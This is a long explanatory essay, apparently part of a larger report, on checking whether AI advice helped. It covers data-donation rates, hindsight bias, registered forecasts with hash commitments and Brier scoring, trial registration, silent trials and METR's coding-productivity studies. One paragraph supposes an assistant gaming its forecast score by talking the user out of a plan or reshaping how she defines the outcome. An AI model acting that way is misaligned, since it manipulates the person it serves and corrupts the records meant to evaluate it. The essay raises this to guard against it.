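Logs are cheap to collect. Karnam and colleagues paid people $5 for their conversations, far less than twelve weeks of paid prompts would cost. But many people refuse to share their logs, and those who agree may be unusual. In *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces*, Yang, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) surveyed TikTok users and then invited all of them to donate their viewing histories. Their rate of usable donations was the lowest of four studies.

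| Study | Records | People surveyed or eligible | People who shared | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | TikTok viewing histories | 1,590 | 107 | 7% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Character.AI chats | 1,131 | 237 | 21% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | ChatGPT histories | 2,884 | 767 | 27% |
| Pew Research Center | Web browsing | 1,102 | 992 | 90% |

The 90% figure comes from a standing panel whose members had already joined a digital tracking programme, so it is weak evidence of how many people outside the panel would agree.

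The studies by Yang and by Sehgal differ on whether donors are typical. Yang and colleagues used their survey to sort people by how likely they were to be addicted to TikTok. The "highly likely" group made up 27% of the people surveyed but 36% of the donors. This may be due to the researchers' screening rather than to who was willing to donate. They accepted only histories with at least 90 days of viewing and turned away 48 people with fewer, which would have removed light users.

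Sehgal and colleagues found no such difference. They asked the 767 people who had donated ChatGPT histories to share their Prolific records as well. The 425 who agreed had sent ChatGPT a median of 1.18 messages a day, the same as the 342 who did not. This is reassuring about who agrees to share a second record. But all 767 had already shared their chats, and the comparison doesn't cover the earlier stage, when most of the 2,884 eligible people dropped out.

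The missing people probably matter more for ratings of AI help than these comparisons suggest. Karnam and colleagues accepted only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. That rule suits a study of how use changes over time, but record-informed ratings collected under it would miss anyone who got bad advice and soon gave up. Prompts sent only during use leave the same gap. Researchers should instead invite people on their first day of use and follow up with those who stop.

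### Privacy, retention and tampering

People tell assistants things they wouldn't tell a researcher. Health (10.1%) and finance (9.4%) were the most common topics in the histories that Karnam and colleagues studied, and by the middle of 2025 most participants had revealed personal data. Mara's chat might also name a supplier or an employee who never agreed to take part.

Researchers have protected donors in several ways, each with a drawback. Karnam and colleagues didn't collect the file containing names and email addresses. Phang and colleagues let no one read the conversations and kept only the categories that classifiers assigned. Because the work took place inside OpenAI, they could still link those categories to survey answers from more than 4,000 users, which outside researchers can't easily do. Voncken didn't link survey answers to logs, which is safer for donors but rules out the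 comparison that matters here, between a person's rating and their own log.

A rating screen can avoid much of this, since only Mara has to read her chat. Her device could display the conversation, apply the rule for excerpts and send the researchers only her two ratings and her answers to the factual questions. The researchers would then have to trust her answers or ask her permission to check a small sample.

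The log also has to still exist at the time of the rating. Article 15 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people the right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, and the donors in *Bowling with ChatGPT* used it to get their chats. The right covers only what the company still has. The GDPR sets no minimum period for keeping a conversation, and it bars organisations from keeping personal data for longer than they need it. TikTok provides only the last 180 days of viewing history, whereas the donated ChatGPT histories went back as far as December 2022.

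A rating after twelve weeks would fall within either limit, but one after a year would fall outside TikTok's. Mara could also delete the chat herself while tidying up. The simplest precaution is to export the conversation on the day it takes place. Researchers also face deletion deadlines. Karnam and colleagues will delete their data within three years of finishing the project, after which nobody can recheck the labels against the text.

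Someone could also change the log. The company that runs the assistant holds the original and has an interest in the rating. Mara's export is an ordinary text file that she could easily edit, perhaps to support a refund claim. She probably wouldn't notice if someone else edited it, since participants in the memory experiment often accepted sentences they had never seen. Zindulka and colleagues also cite research in which AI-edited images and videos gave people false memories, so a doctored record could do more harm than no record.

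A digital fingerprint offers some protection against later changes to the chat file. A standard program turns the file into a short string of characters, and changing even one letter produces a different string. Mara's software could send the fingerprint to an independent archive on the first day without sending the chat itself. In week 12, anyone who has the file could recalculate the fingerprint and check whether it matches the archived one.

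A match shows that the file hasn't changed since the first day, but the file may have been incomplete from the start. Yang and colleagues mention that Meta had to admit it had released incomplete data to researchers. To check TikTok's logs, Yang and colleagues compared some of their own activity on the app with the histories TikTok gave them, and found nothing missing. Researchers could do the same with an assistant by holding a few test conversations, including some with edited messages and regenerated answers, and comparing screenshots with the export.

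## Registering predictions before the outcome is known

The log doesn't include Mara's own forecast of 40%, and by week 12 hindsight bias may have changed the figure she remembers. If she had registered the forecast on the first day, she could look it up.

### Remembered forecasts

In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) tested how well people remember their own forecasts, using President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. They gave students at two Israeli universities a list of fifteen possible outcomes of a visit, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. The students gave each outcome a probability from 0% to 100%, without knowing they would be asked about these figures again. Weeks or months later they filled in the list a second time, trying to repeat their original answers. Those who had forgotten an answer gave the figure they thought they would have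 chosen on the eve of the visit. After that, the students said which outcomes they believed had happened.

Most students (67%) erred mainly by remembering their predictions as closer to the outcome than they had been. Ordinary forgetting should have pushed their errors towards the outcome about as often as away from it. This hindsight bias was clearest for events students believed had happened, where 74% mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they had. For events they believed had not happened, 57% mostly remembered giving lower ones, which could be due to chance.

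The bias seemed to become more common with a longer wait, at least for events that students thought had happened. For these events, 67% of students showed it after two weeks and 84% after three to six months (nearly eight for one group, going by the dates in the report). This increase falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. For events that students thought had not happened, the share fell from 64% to 51%. Mara's case could fit either pattern, depending on whether she thinks of a success that didn't happen or a disappointment that did.

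These percentages count people, so they don't show how far anyone's memory moved. Fischhoff and Beyth estimated that by fitting lines to the typical remembered figure for each original one:

event believed to have happened: remembered = 54 + 0.37 × original

event believed not to have happened: remembered = 7 + 0.63 × original

A student who had written 40% would typically remember 69% if they thought the event had happened and 32% if they didn't. If Mara is like these students, she now remembers her 40% as about 32%. Individual students' memories will have varied around these figures. Only 53% of those who made predictions were in class for the second questionnaire, and the researchers mailed it to the others whose addresses they had.

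Another group of students made no predictions before the visits. When asked afterward what they would have predicted, they gave answers biased in the same direction, so having stated a forecast gave the others little protection against the bias. The students also forgot how often they had been surprised. They believed that 10% of the events they had rated impossible had occurred, but they remembered giving very few of the events that occurred a probability below 30%. Fischhoff and Beyth suggest that someone who forgets being surprised has less reason to forecast differently next time.

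### The size and forms of hindsight bias

Later reviews put the average effect between small and moderate. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, described as small. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found a difference of 0.39 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.36 to 0.42). A correlation of 0.17 corresponds to about 0.35 standard deviations when the groups are of equal size, so the two estimates are similar. Both reviews found larger effects for general-knowledge questions, such as the height of a tower, and the 2004 review found smaller ones for real events. Mara's forecast is about a real event, so the average may overstate her error.

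Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, distinguish three forms of the bias:

- *Memory distortion* is misremembering an earlier judgement. Mara recalls having said 20%.
- *Inevitability* is the belief that events had to turn out as they did. Mara decides that no bookkeeping program could have worked in a shop like hers.
- *Foreseeability* is the belief that one could have predicted the outcome oneself. Mara is sure she knew all along.

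A registered prediction of 40% corrects the memory distortion directly. It is also evidence about foreseeability, because it shows she doubted the program but was far from certain it would fail. It can't show whether the failure was inevitable, which depends on how the program works in other shops.

The bias can also make an outcome seem less predictable than it did beforehand. Roese and Vohs suggest that people who feel in control of a situation that goes badly, such as a setback at work, tend to claim that nobody could have seen it coming, while bystanders claim that they saw it coming. Mara chose the program herself, so she might remember having been more hopeful than she was. Without a record, someone correcting her memory wouldn't know which way to adjust it.

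Warning people about hindsight bias has had limited success, according to Blank, Musch and Pohl (2007) in *Hindsight Bias*. Roese and Vohs favour *consider the opposite*, a technique in which people explain how a different outcome could have happened. In one experiment, physicians who had to give a reason for each possible diagnosis showed less bias after learning the correct one, though some bias remained. The technique can backfire if people have to think of too many reasons, because the effort makes the alternatives seem unlikely. Roese and Vohs call it consistently effective, but in the review by Guilbault and colleagues, studies that tried to reduce the bias did not find less of it. That review pooled different kinds of attempt, so it may have missed an effective one. A stored number is a safer remedy because it doesn't require Mara to forget what she now knows.

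### What an entry contains

A registry entry should be clear enough for someone who has never met Mara to decide in week 12 whether the claim came true. Hers might contain the following:

| Field | Mara's entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | With the program, Mara will spend at least five fewer hours a week on her accounts by week 12 |
| Assistant's probability | 80% |
| Mara's own probability | 40% |
| Resolution date | The last day of week 12 |
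| Test | Average weekly hours in the two weeks before installation, minus the average in weeks 11 and 12, both from a timer app |
| Judge | Her accountant, who sees the timer's records but neither forecast |
| Expected result without the advice | One hour a week saved, with some other program |

Most of the work of registering a prediction is in preparing the test. Mara told the assistant that she spent about ten hours a week on her accounts, estimating from memory. To replace that estimate with a measurement, she would have to keep using her paper ledger for two more weeks and time herself. The entry should also define "accounts", because otherwise she could wait until week 12 to decide whether chasing late payers counts.

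The last line is there because the assistant may not be responsible for all the time saved. Mara was already thinking about software when she opened the chat, so she might have bought a different program anyway. If that program would have saved her an hour, the assistant deserves credit for only one of the two hours she now saves. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the advice, so this line remains a guess, but the outcome can't influence a guess made on the first day.

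Ideally, software would have asked Mara for her own probability twice, first when she expressed doubt in the chat and again after she had read the 80%. The change between her answers would show how far the assistant had persuaded her.

Other fields use similar forms. Each question in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), a project on forecasting with language models, comes with background, resolution criteria and the expected answer type. The World Health Organization's minimum registry entry for a clinical trial includes the treatment, who can take part, the sample size and the main outcomes, according to *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023). With a change of task, Mara's form would also suit a software developer forecasting how much time a coding tool will save.

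### Fixing the date and the text

Mara could alter a forecast in her own notebook, and the company could alter one on its servers. An independent registry that timestamps each entry on arrival prevents both. The date matters because a late forecaster can look up the answer. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) compared AI systems on ForecastBench, which scores forecasts of real events, and excluded three models because they had missed the deadline. Those models could have used search tools to find out what had happened.

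Mara may not want strangers to read about her accounts, in which case she can publish only the entry's digital fingerprint, or *hash*. She first adds a long random string r to the text of the entry, m, and computes the hash of the two together:

c = H(m + r)

She then posts c publicly, somewhere that records the date, and keeps m and r to herself. In week 12 she reveals both. Anyone can recompute the hash and check that it equals c, so she can't change her 40% to 20% without being detected. This procedure is called a *hash commitment*, and it works only if nobody can find a different text with the same hash.

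The random string keeps the forecast secret. Without it, someone who knew the standard wording of an entry could compute the hash for every whole percentage from 0 to 100 and see which one matched.

A company could still get around hash commitments by posting three hashes on the same day, for forecasts of 20%, 50% and 80%, and later revealing only the one that looked best. To prevent this, the registry would have to allow one entry per claim, list every hash publicly and count a forecast that its owner never reveals as a failure.

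### Scoring the forecasts

The usual score for a forecast of a yes-or-no event is the *Brier score*:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Mara saved two hours a week, not five, so o is 0.

| Forecast | Probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant, registered | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Mara, registered | 0.4 | 0.16 |
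| Mara, as she now remembers it | 0.2 | 0.04 |

Always answering 50% earns 0.25 whatever happens, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) notes, so Mara did better than that and the assistant did much worse. But her memory makes her look four times as accurate as she was. It also widens her lead over the assistant from 0.48 to 0.60, which could make her rating harsher than the record justifies. (The slip from 40% to 20% is larger than the one typical of the students in 1972. A remembered 32% would score 0.10.)

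The Brier score has a property that makes it suitable for a registry, because forecasters can't expect to improve their scores by reporting a number they don't believe. Suppose someone believes the chance of success is q but reports p. By their own lights, the average score will be

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term on the right doesn't depend on p, and the first is zero only when p equals q. Mara, who believes the probability is 0.4, would expect a score of 0.24 if she reported 0.4 and 0.28 if she reported 0.2. Statisticians call a score with this property *strictly proper*.

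A single outcome is weak evidence about either forecaster. Even if the assistant's 80% was right, it would score 0.64 one time in five. The program's failure is three times as likely if the true chance of success was 40% as if it was 80%, which favours Mara's figure but is far from conclusive. A developer could learn much more from the entries of many users. If the assistant's 80% forecasts were accurate, between 72 and 88 of 100 unrelated claims given that forecast should come true about 95% of the time. If only 60 did, the assistant would be overconfident.

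Forecasts are *calibrated* if events given an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) measures calibration separately, since a good Brier score doesn't show that forecasts are calibrated. It sorts forecasts into ten probability bands and compares the average forecast in each band with the share of those events that happened.

### What registration changed in medicine

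Most of the evidence on registration comes from clinical trials. Researchers who register a trial don't usually give a probability, but they commit to a *primary outcome*, the main result by which they will judge the treatment. Without that commitment, they could measure many things and feature whichever one improved.

In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published in 2000 or later. All of the later trials were registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones were.

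Other results from the later trials support the idea that registration made the difference. Twelve of the 25 found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than their main outcome, so almost half could have reported a success if researchers had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards. Kaplan and Irvin also checked whether the later trials used tougher comparisons, but researchers used placebos about as often in both periods (60% and 64%).

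Kaplan and Irvin say they can't show that registration caused the change. Ordinary heart care had improved, which leaves less room for a new drug to help, and the institute had become more involved in running trials. Funding for 18 of the 25 later trials had also begun before the US registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. Researchers probably registered many of these after the work was under way, though still before they published the results.

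Researchers may register one outcome and report another. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. They compared each article with the plan written before the trial began and found discrepancies in 58 (87%). The trials' researchers had correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and had added 365 outcomes without saying they were new.

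The team wrote to the journals about all 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received, although all five journals had endorsed reporting guidelines that require authors to declare such changes. Checking each trial took one to seven hours, which helps explain why few people do it.

Broader reviews find the same problem at a lower rate. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies* combined 89 audits and estimated that between 29% and 37% of studies changed their primary outcome. Many of the audits did not record whether researchers had disclosed the change, so some of these cases may be harmless. In *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes*, an audit of trials in gastroenterology and liver disease, 32 of 56 discrepancies (57%) favoured a statistically significant result.

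For AI help, somebody therefore has to compare the entry with the eventual rating. In one experiment described in the 2023 review, sending peer reviewers information about a study's registration did not reduce discrepancies. A rating screen could do better by showing Mara the registered claim, the probabilities and the measured result together. The registry should also keep every version of an entry, because researchers often edit theirs. *Funding source and primary outcome changes in clinical trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* reports that a significant proportion of trials had their primary outcomes altered after the listed start and completion dates.

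### Silent trials and public forecasts

Hospitals can register predictions without letting them affect the result by running a *silent trial*. An AI model makes predictions about real patients as they arrive, but the clinicians treating those patients never see the predictions. Researchers later compare the predictions with what happened.

Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, ran a silent trial at a children's hospital in Toronto. Their model used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney had an obstruction that would need surgery. They measured how often it would rank a randomly chosen obstructed kidney above an unobstructed one. The figure was 90% on the original data. In the silent trial it was 50%, no better than guessing, and the model flagged every kidney as obstructed.

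Much of the trouble came from the image files, which arrived in a different format from the training images. Once the researchers converted the files in the same way, the figure rose to about 85%, and after retraining it reached 91% to 92% in a second silent trial. Nobody could have found this fault by asking clinicians later how helpful the model had been, because it had never advised them.

Other hospitals have used the same approach. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a six-month study that stored length-of-stay predictions for 1,052 admissions without showing them to clinicians. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such studies published between 2015 and 2025. Few reported checking the model's output against what clinicians found on the spot, and there were no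 formal guidelines for running a silent trial. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that some of the reviewers want hospitals to be required to run one before adopting an AI tool.

Public registries of AI forecasts now exist too, mostly for news events. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, gives the same questions to AI systems and professional forecasters and scores them when the answers are known. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to be statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by about 20 points. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) writes that the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, similarly found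 in July that AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters.

An assistant that can forecast elections may still be poor at forecasting Mara's working week. Thousands of articles cover an election, but the assistant's only information about her shop was what she had typed in 25 minutes. Another difference is that Metaculus scores forecasts on questions that its staff and users have worded carefully, while an assistant giving advice chooses its own claims.

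### Vague and safe claims

Mara could not have registered anything testable if the assistant had said only that the program would "save you a lot of time". *Completeness and consistency of primary outcome reporting in COVID-19 publications* found that even professional researchers had completely defined only 54% of the primary outcomes they registered for early COVID-19 trials. Software could refuse an entry that lacks a number, a date or a test, or ask the assistant to restate its claim.

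A precise prediction can be worthless if it is almost certain to come true. Suppose 95% of shops save at least ten minutes a week with any bookkeeping program. An assistant that always gives this prediction a 95% chance will have an average Brier score of 0.0475, which looks excellent but requires no knowledge of any particular shop. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) makes the same point about prediction markets, and compares each model with a forecast that always gives the rate at which such events happen.

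Another solution is to adjust for difficulty. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) uses the score

adjusted score = (p − o)² − (m − o)² + average difficulty

where m is a reference forecast, such as a market price. The last term is the same for every question, so it doesn't affect comparisons. Suppose records from other shops suggest that 30% of them save five hours a week. Leaving out the constant, the assistant's score becomes 0.64 − 0.09, or 0.55, and Mara's becomes 0.16 − 0.09, or 0.07. Both did worse than someone who had just looked up the 30%. On the ten-minute claim, an assistant that said 97% would gain less than 0.002 over the reference when it came true.

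### Missing entries and disputed results

A registry can't be used to check claims that nobody entered. *Registration and primary outcome reporting in behavioral health trials* found that researchers had registered only 68 of 136 trials before they began, and those trials at least had published plans. An assistant makes many small predictions in a conversation, often without a number, and a company that chose which to register would choose the ones likely to come true. A program could instead register every claim that meets a rule written in advance, such as any recommendation with a stated benefit. Mara would still need to enter her own forecasts, and people who have to fill in a form each time will probably stop doing it.

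People may also disagree about whether a prediction came true. Fischhoff and Beyth asked students what had happened on two of the most widely covered trips of the year, and the students often disagreed with one another and with press reports. The time Mara spends on her accounts is much harder for outsiders to check. She might leave out the hour she lost to the crash, or forget to start the timer. Her accountant should therefore get the timer's records on the last day of week 12, before anyone argues about them. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), the news page of a public record of AI forecasts, takes a similar precaution by linking each item to an archived copy of its source. The entry also needs a rule for cancelling the forecast, in case Mara sells the shop in week 8.

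### Benefits that nobody forecast

A registered prediction tests one claim and can't replace a rating. Suppose the program stops Mara from paying a supplier's invoice twice, saving her $400. Her entry is about hours, so the $400 would not affect either forecast's score, but it should clearly count in a rating of the help.

Counting every unexpected benefit would cause the opposite problem. If researchers test 20 unrelated outcomes of a useless treatment at the conventional threshold, the chance that at least one will show a significant benefit is about 40%. Someone who checks enough possible effects of a bookkeeping program will also find some that look good, and a company with access to her data could check a great many.

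In clinical trials, researchers may add or change an outcome as long as they say so and explain why, and Goldacre and colleagues counted openly declared changes as correct reporting. Mara could likewise list the $400 under a heading for unregistered benefits, alongside unregistered costs such as the afternoon of the crash. If the program seems good at catching duplicate invoices, she can register that as a prediction for the next twelve weeks.

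### When the forecast changes the outcome

The assistant's 80% forecast may have affected whether the program worked. A confident forecast could have encouraged Mara to spend a weekend setting the program up properly, or made her so relaxed that she skipped the training videos. A forecast that helps bring about what it predicts is *self-fulfilling*, and one that helps prevent it is *self-defeating*. *AI as an intervention* argues that developers of medical AI should regard a model's output as something that changes patients' outcomes, much as a treatment does.

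Clinicians in the kidney study did not see the model's predictions, because the predictions could have influenced the outcome. The researchers counted a kidney as obstructed if the child eventually had surgery to relieve the blockage. If surgeons had operated because they saw a high probability, the model would have appeared to be right.

Self-fulfilling forecasts also undermine the argument that the Brier score rewards honesty, because that argument treats the true chance q as fixed. Suppose Mara will spend the weekend setting up the program only if she expects it to work. If the assistant says 80%, she does the work and the chance of success is 80%. If it says 20%, she doesn't bother and the chance is 20%. Both forecasts are calibrated and have an average score of 0.16, yet Mara is much better off hearing 80%.

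An assistant that cared only about its score could do better still by predicting a 0% chance and then talking Mara out of using the program, which would give it a perfect score of 0. Because she keeps asking it for help during the twelve weeks, it could also influence the result later, for example by persuading her that sorting receipts doesn't count as bookkeeping. That would bring her closer, on paper, to the five hours. The written definition and the independent judge make this kind of persuasion harder, but they can't stop the assistant from changing what she does.

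Researchers could borrow from silent trials to measure how much seeing the probability changes the outcome. The assistant would recommend the program to everyone and register its probability, but only a randomly chosen half of users would see it before deciding. Researchers would then compare the hours saved in the two groups, including people who decided against the program. Users who didn't see the probability would have to decide without a forecast that could have helped them if it was good.

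## Forecast, recording and memory compared: time saved by coding tools

Few studies contain a forecast, a record of what happened and a later estimate from the same people. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, collected all three in an experiment on how much time an AI tool saves, a question close to Mara's.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which used the AI tools of February to June 2025. The 16 participants regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to, and had worked on their projects for five years on average. METR paid them $150 an hour for work they already wanted to do.

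### A coin flip for each task

Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether the developer could use AI on each task. They assigned 25 early tasks by a different random method, but leaving those out barely changes the result. When AI was allowed, developers could choose any tool or none, and most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. On the other tasks, they could not use generative AI.

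The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, at about two hours each. After each one they noted how long they had worked on it, including any changes another developer had asked for in review. The main result rests on these notes. Becker and colleagues fitted the equation

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + error

Here T is the time the task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 if not, and F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The percentage change in time is e^β − 1, so a β of 0.17 means 19% more time. The equation includes F because tasks vary greatly in size. By chance, slightly harder tasks fell into the AI group (an average forecast of 116 minutes against 106), and the raw average time was 34% higher in that group. Adjusting for the forecasts reduced the difference to 19%.

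Developers also recorded their screens for most tasks. People who knew how to program watched 128 of these recordings, totalling 143 hours, and labelled the developer's activity with a precision of about ten seconds. They used 27 categories, such as writing code, reading documentation and waiting for the AI to answer. The researchers then excluded tasks where the developer had broken the rules, where more than a tenth of the recording was faulty, or where the recording's length differed by more than 20% from the time the developer reported. That left 74 recordings, totalling 84 hours.

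The labels showed that when developers could use AI, they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, checking the AI's output and doing nothing visible on screen. Reviewing and cleaning up the output took about 9% of their time, and waiting for it took 4%. These shares describe short tasks best, because the labellers began with the shortest recordings.

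The recordings were also a check on the developers' notes, which proved to be good records of how long they had worked. Tasks with AI took 25% longer by the length of the recordings and 24% longer by the developers' own figures for the same tasks.

### What the gap shows

In a survey at the end of the study, developers rated how much AI had changed the time their tasks took. An answer of 1 meant no change and 2 meant twice as fast, so 1.25 meant 20% less time. Each developer's closing interview took place between one day and about six weeks after their last task. Becker and colleagues had also asked outside experts to predict the result.

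| Source | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured | +19% (interval +2% to +39%) |

The measured result was 43 points away from the developers' forecast, and their later estimate had moved only 4 points towards it.

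Faulty memory may explain only part of this error. The interviewers' outline had them go through each developer's logged tasks before the main questions, so many developers had probably just seen their own times. The outside experts, who had nothing to remember, made a bigger error in the same direction.

A simpler explanation is that developers had to estimate something that never happened. A developer fixes a particular bug once, with AI or without it. The time saved is the difference between how long the fix took and how long it would have taken the other way, which the developer never experienced and the log doesn't record.

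Developers did too few tasks to judge the effect of AI by comparing tasks done with and without it. The average developer did about eight or nine with AI and seven without. Developers forecast that tasks would take about 110 minutes on average without AI, with a standard deviation of about 70. The difference between the two averages would then vary by about 36 minutes by chance alone, whereas a 19% slowdown is 21 minutes. Some of the spread is between developers, so the chance variation for one person is probably a little lower. Someone who can't see the effect in their own experience is likely to fall back on what they expected.

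This error differs from hindsight bias because the developers couldn't observe the outcome, and their account of it stayed close to the forecast.

Working with AI may also have seemed faster because it felt easier. Some developers said it took less effort, though others noticed no difference, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study.

METR had developers rate their effort after each task but did not ask how much time they thought AI had saved. The trial therefore can't show whether developers believed AI had saved them 20% of their time as soon as they finished a task or only came to believe it later. Asking for this estimate right after each task and again at the end would distinguish poor judgement from poor memory.

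The forecasts were somewhat informative. Developers' estimates of how long tasks would take correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, and AI didn't slow them down on the tasks where they expected it to help most. They had some idea of which tasks suited AI, but they generally overestimated how much it would help.

The 19% slowdown was measured with tools that are now old, among experts working on code they knew very well, and its confidence interval nearly reaches zero. The gap between the developers' later estimate and the measured result is more certain, because even a slowdown of 2% would leave that estimate off by 22 percentage points. Mara is in a better position than the developers were because she does her accounts every week, so two timed weeks with her paper ledger would give a reasonable estimate of how long the work takes without the program.

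### When people won't work without AI

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the experiment's results were unreliable, mainly because more developers were refusing to take part if it meant working without AI.

The experiment had 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the returning developers' time by 18% (interval −38% to +9%) and the new recruits' time by 4% (−15% to +9%), but both intervals include zero.

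Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that could take two hours with AI but 20 by hand, explaining, "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed." Another developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier.

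Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take 2 hours by hand and 1.9 with AI, and two that each take 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. Across all ten, AI cuts the time from 56 hours to 19.2, or by 66%. If the developer submits only the eight small ones, the experiment will measure a saving of 5%. Mara's unanswered prompts caused the same problem, because the missing reports were the ones that differed most from the rest.

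An independent analysis of METR's data fits this account. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 6% speed-up overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If developers withheld a larger share of those tasks than of others, the overall figure is too low. The analysis can't estimate the effect on tasks that nobody submitted.

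Even the minutes worked became harder to record. Developers often worked on something unrelated while an agent ran, and some told METR they found it difficult to say how long the original task had taken. In 2025 most of them had worked with the AI on one thing at a time.

METR thinks coding tools probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, based largely on conversations with participants. It calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. The experiment was designed to replace people's impressions with measurement, but this conclusion again relies largely on impressions, which METR had already shown can be far off.

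Participants can also forget how they used the tools. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a developer from the first trial says the models have become much more capable since then and adds, "I'm trying to recall if I was even using agents at the start."

### Estimating the saving from transcripts

Coding agents save a transcript of every session, so researchers can study people who would never agree to work without them. METR tried this on 5,305 transcripts that seven of its technical staff had produced in January 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The calculation for each person and day was

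time savings factor = estimated time without AI / estimated time with AI

To measure the time spent with AI, the researcher divided the day into ten-minute windows and added up those in which the person had typed at least one message. A window counted once even if the person was running several agents, which avoids the double counting that was a problem for the developers in the second experiment. But half an hour spent reading the agent's code without typing would add nothing to the total, which would make the factor too high.

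A language model read a condensed transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI to produce the work that succeeded. On average, the model's estimates were within a factor of two or three of 34 human estimates.

The factors ranged from about 1.5 to about 13 across the seven people. METR treats them as a soft upper limit on how much more productive the staff had become, for several reasons. People use an agent mostly where they expect it to work, and the transcripts leave out the rest of the day. Someone who codes with AI for four hours at four times the usual speed, then spends four hours in meetings, has done 20 hours' worth of work in eight, a gain of 2.5 times over the whole day. The model also tended to estimate longer times than the human estimators did. And people did things they would otherwise have skipped, which made up about 47% of the estimated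 time without AI in a sample of eight pieces of work by one person.

Several METR staff members also gave their own estimates, at the end of the working day or the start of the next. All of these were lower than the factors calculated from the transcripts. In the 2025 trial, by contrast, people overestimated the saving. No one had measured how long the work would take by hand, so the lower estimates don't show that the staff had better judgement than the model. The staff also knew about the earlier result and may have lowered their estimates because of it.

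A transcript is therefore good evidence of what someone did with an assistant, but using it to estimate time saved requires a guess, even after reading the full log, as Mara does in week 12.

### What workers remember of 2025

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and academics. It asked them separately about *speed* (how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI) and *value* (how much more useful their work had become).

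The gain in speed and the gain in value can differ widely. Suppose Mara's assistant makes her a chart of sales by weekday in 20 minutes, and making it by hand would have taken her five hours. Her speed gain is 15-fold. But she would never have spent five hours on that chart, and if it is worth an hour of her time, her gain in value is threefold.

The workers' median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value across METR's three value questions. When METR asked about each date with the same wording, the median value gain was 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and 2.5 times for March 2027.

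The 1.3 is a retrospective rating of March 2025, a month during the first trial, given about a year later. It doesn't contradict the trial's finding, because the workers were different people in different jobs and were rating value rather than time. But they may not have relied much on memory. A worker who puts today's gain at 2 and knows the tools have improved could infer that last year's gain was smaller without recalling anything about March 2025.

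METR has doubts about the answers. Seven respondents gave at least two value answers of 10 or more, and METR was confident that the two whose public work it could see had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, so the sample may overrepresent those with strong opinions. METR's own employees reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew how badly people had judged such gains before.

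METR wants to repeat the survey with the same participants. Researchers could then test recall directly by comparing what a person said in 2026 about that year with what they later remember about it. They could also check the forecast of 2.5 times for 2027, at least against participants' own later opinions.

### Working backwards from output

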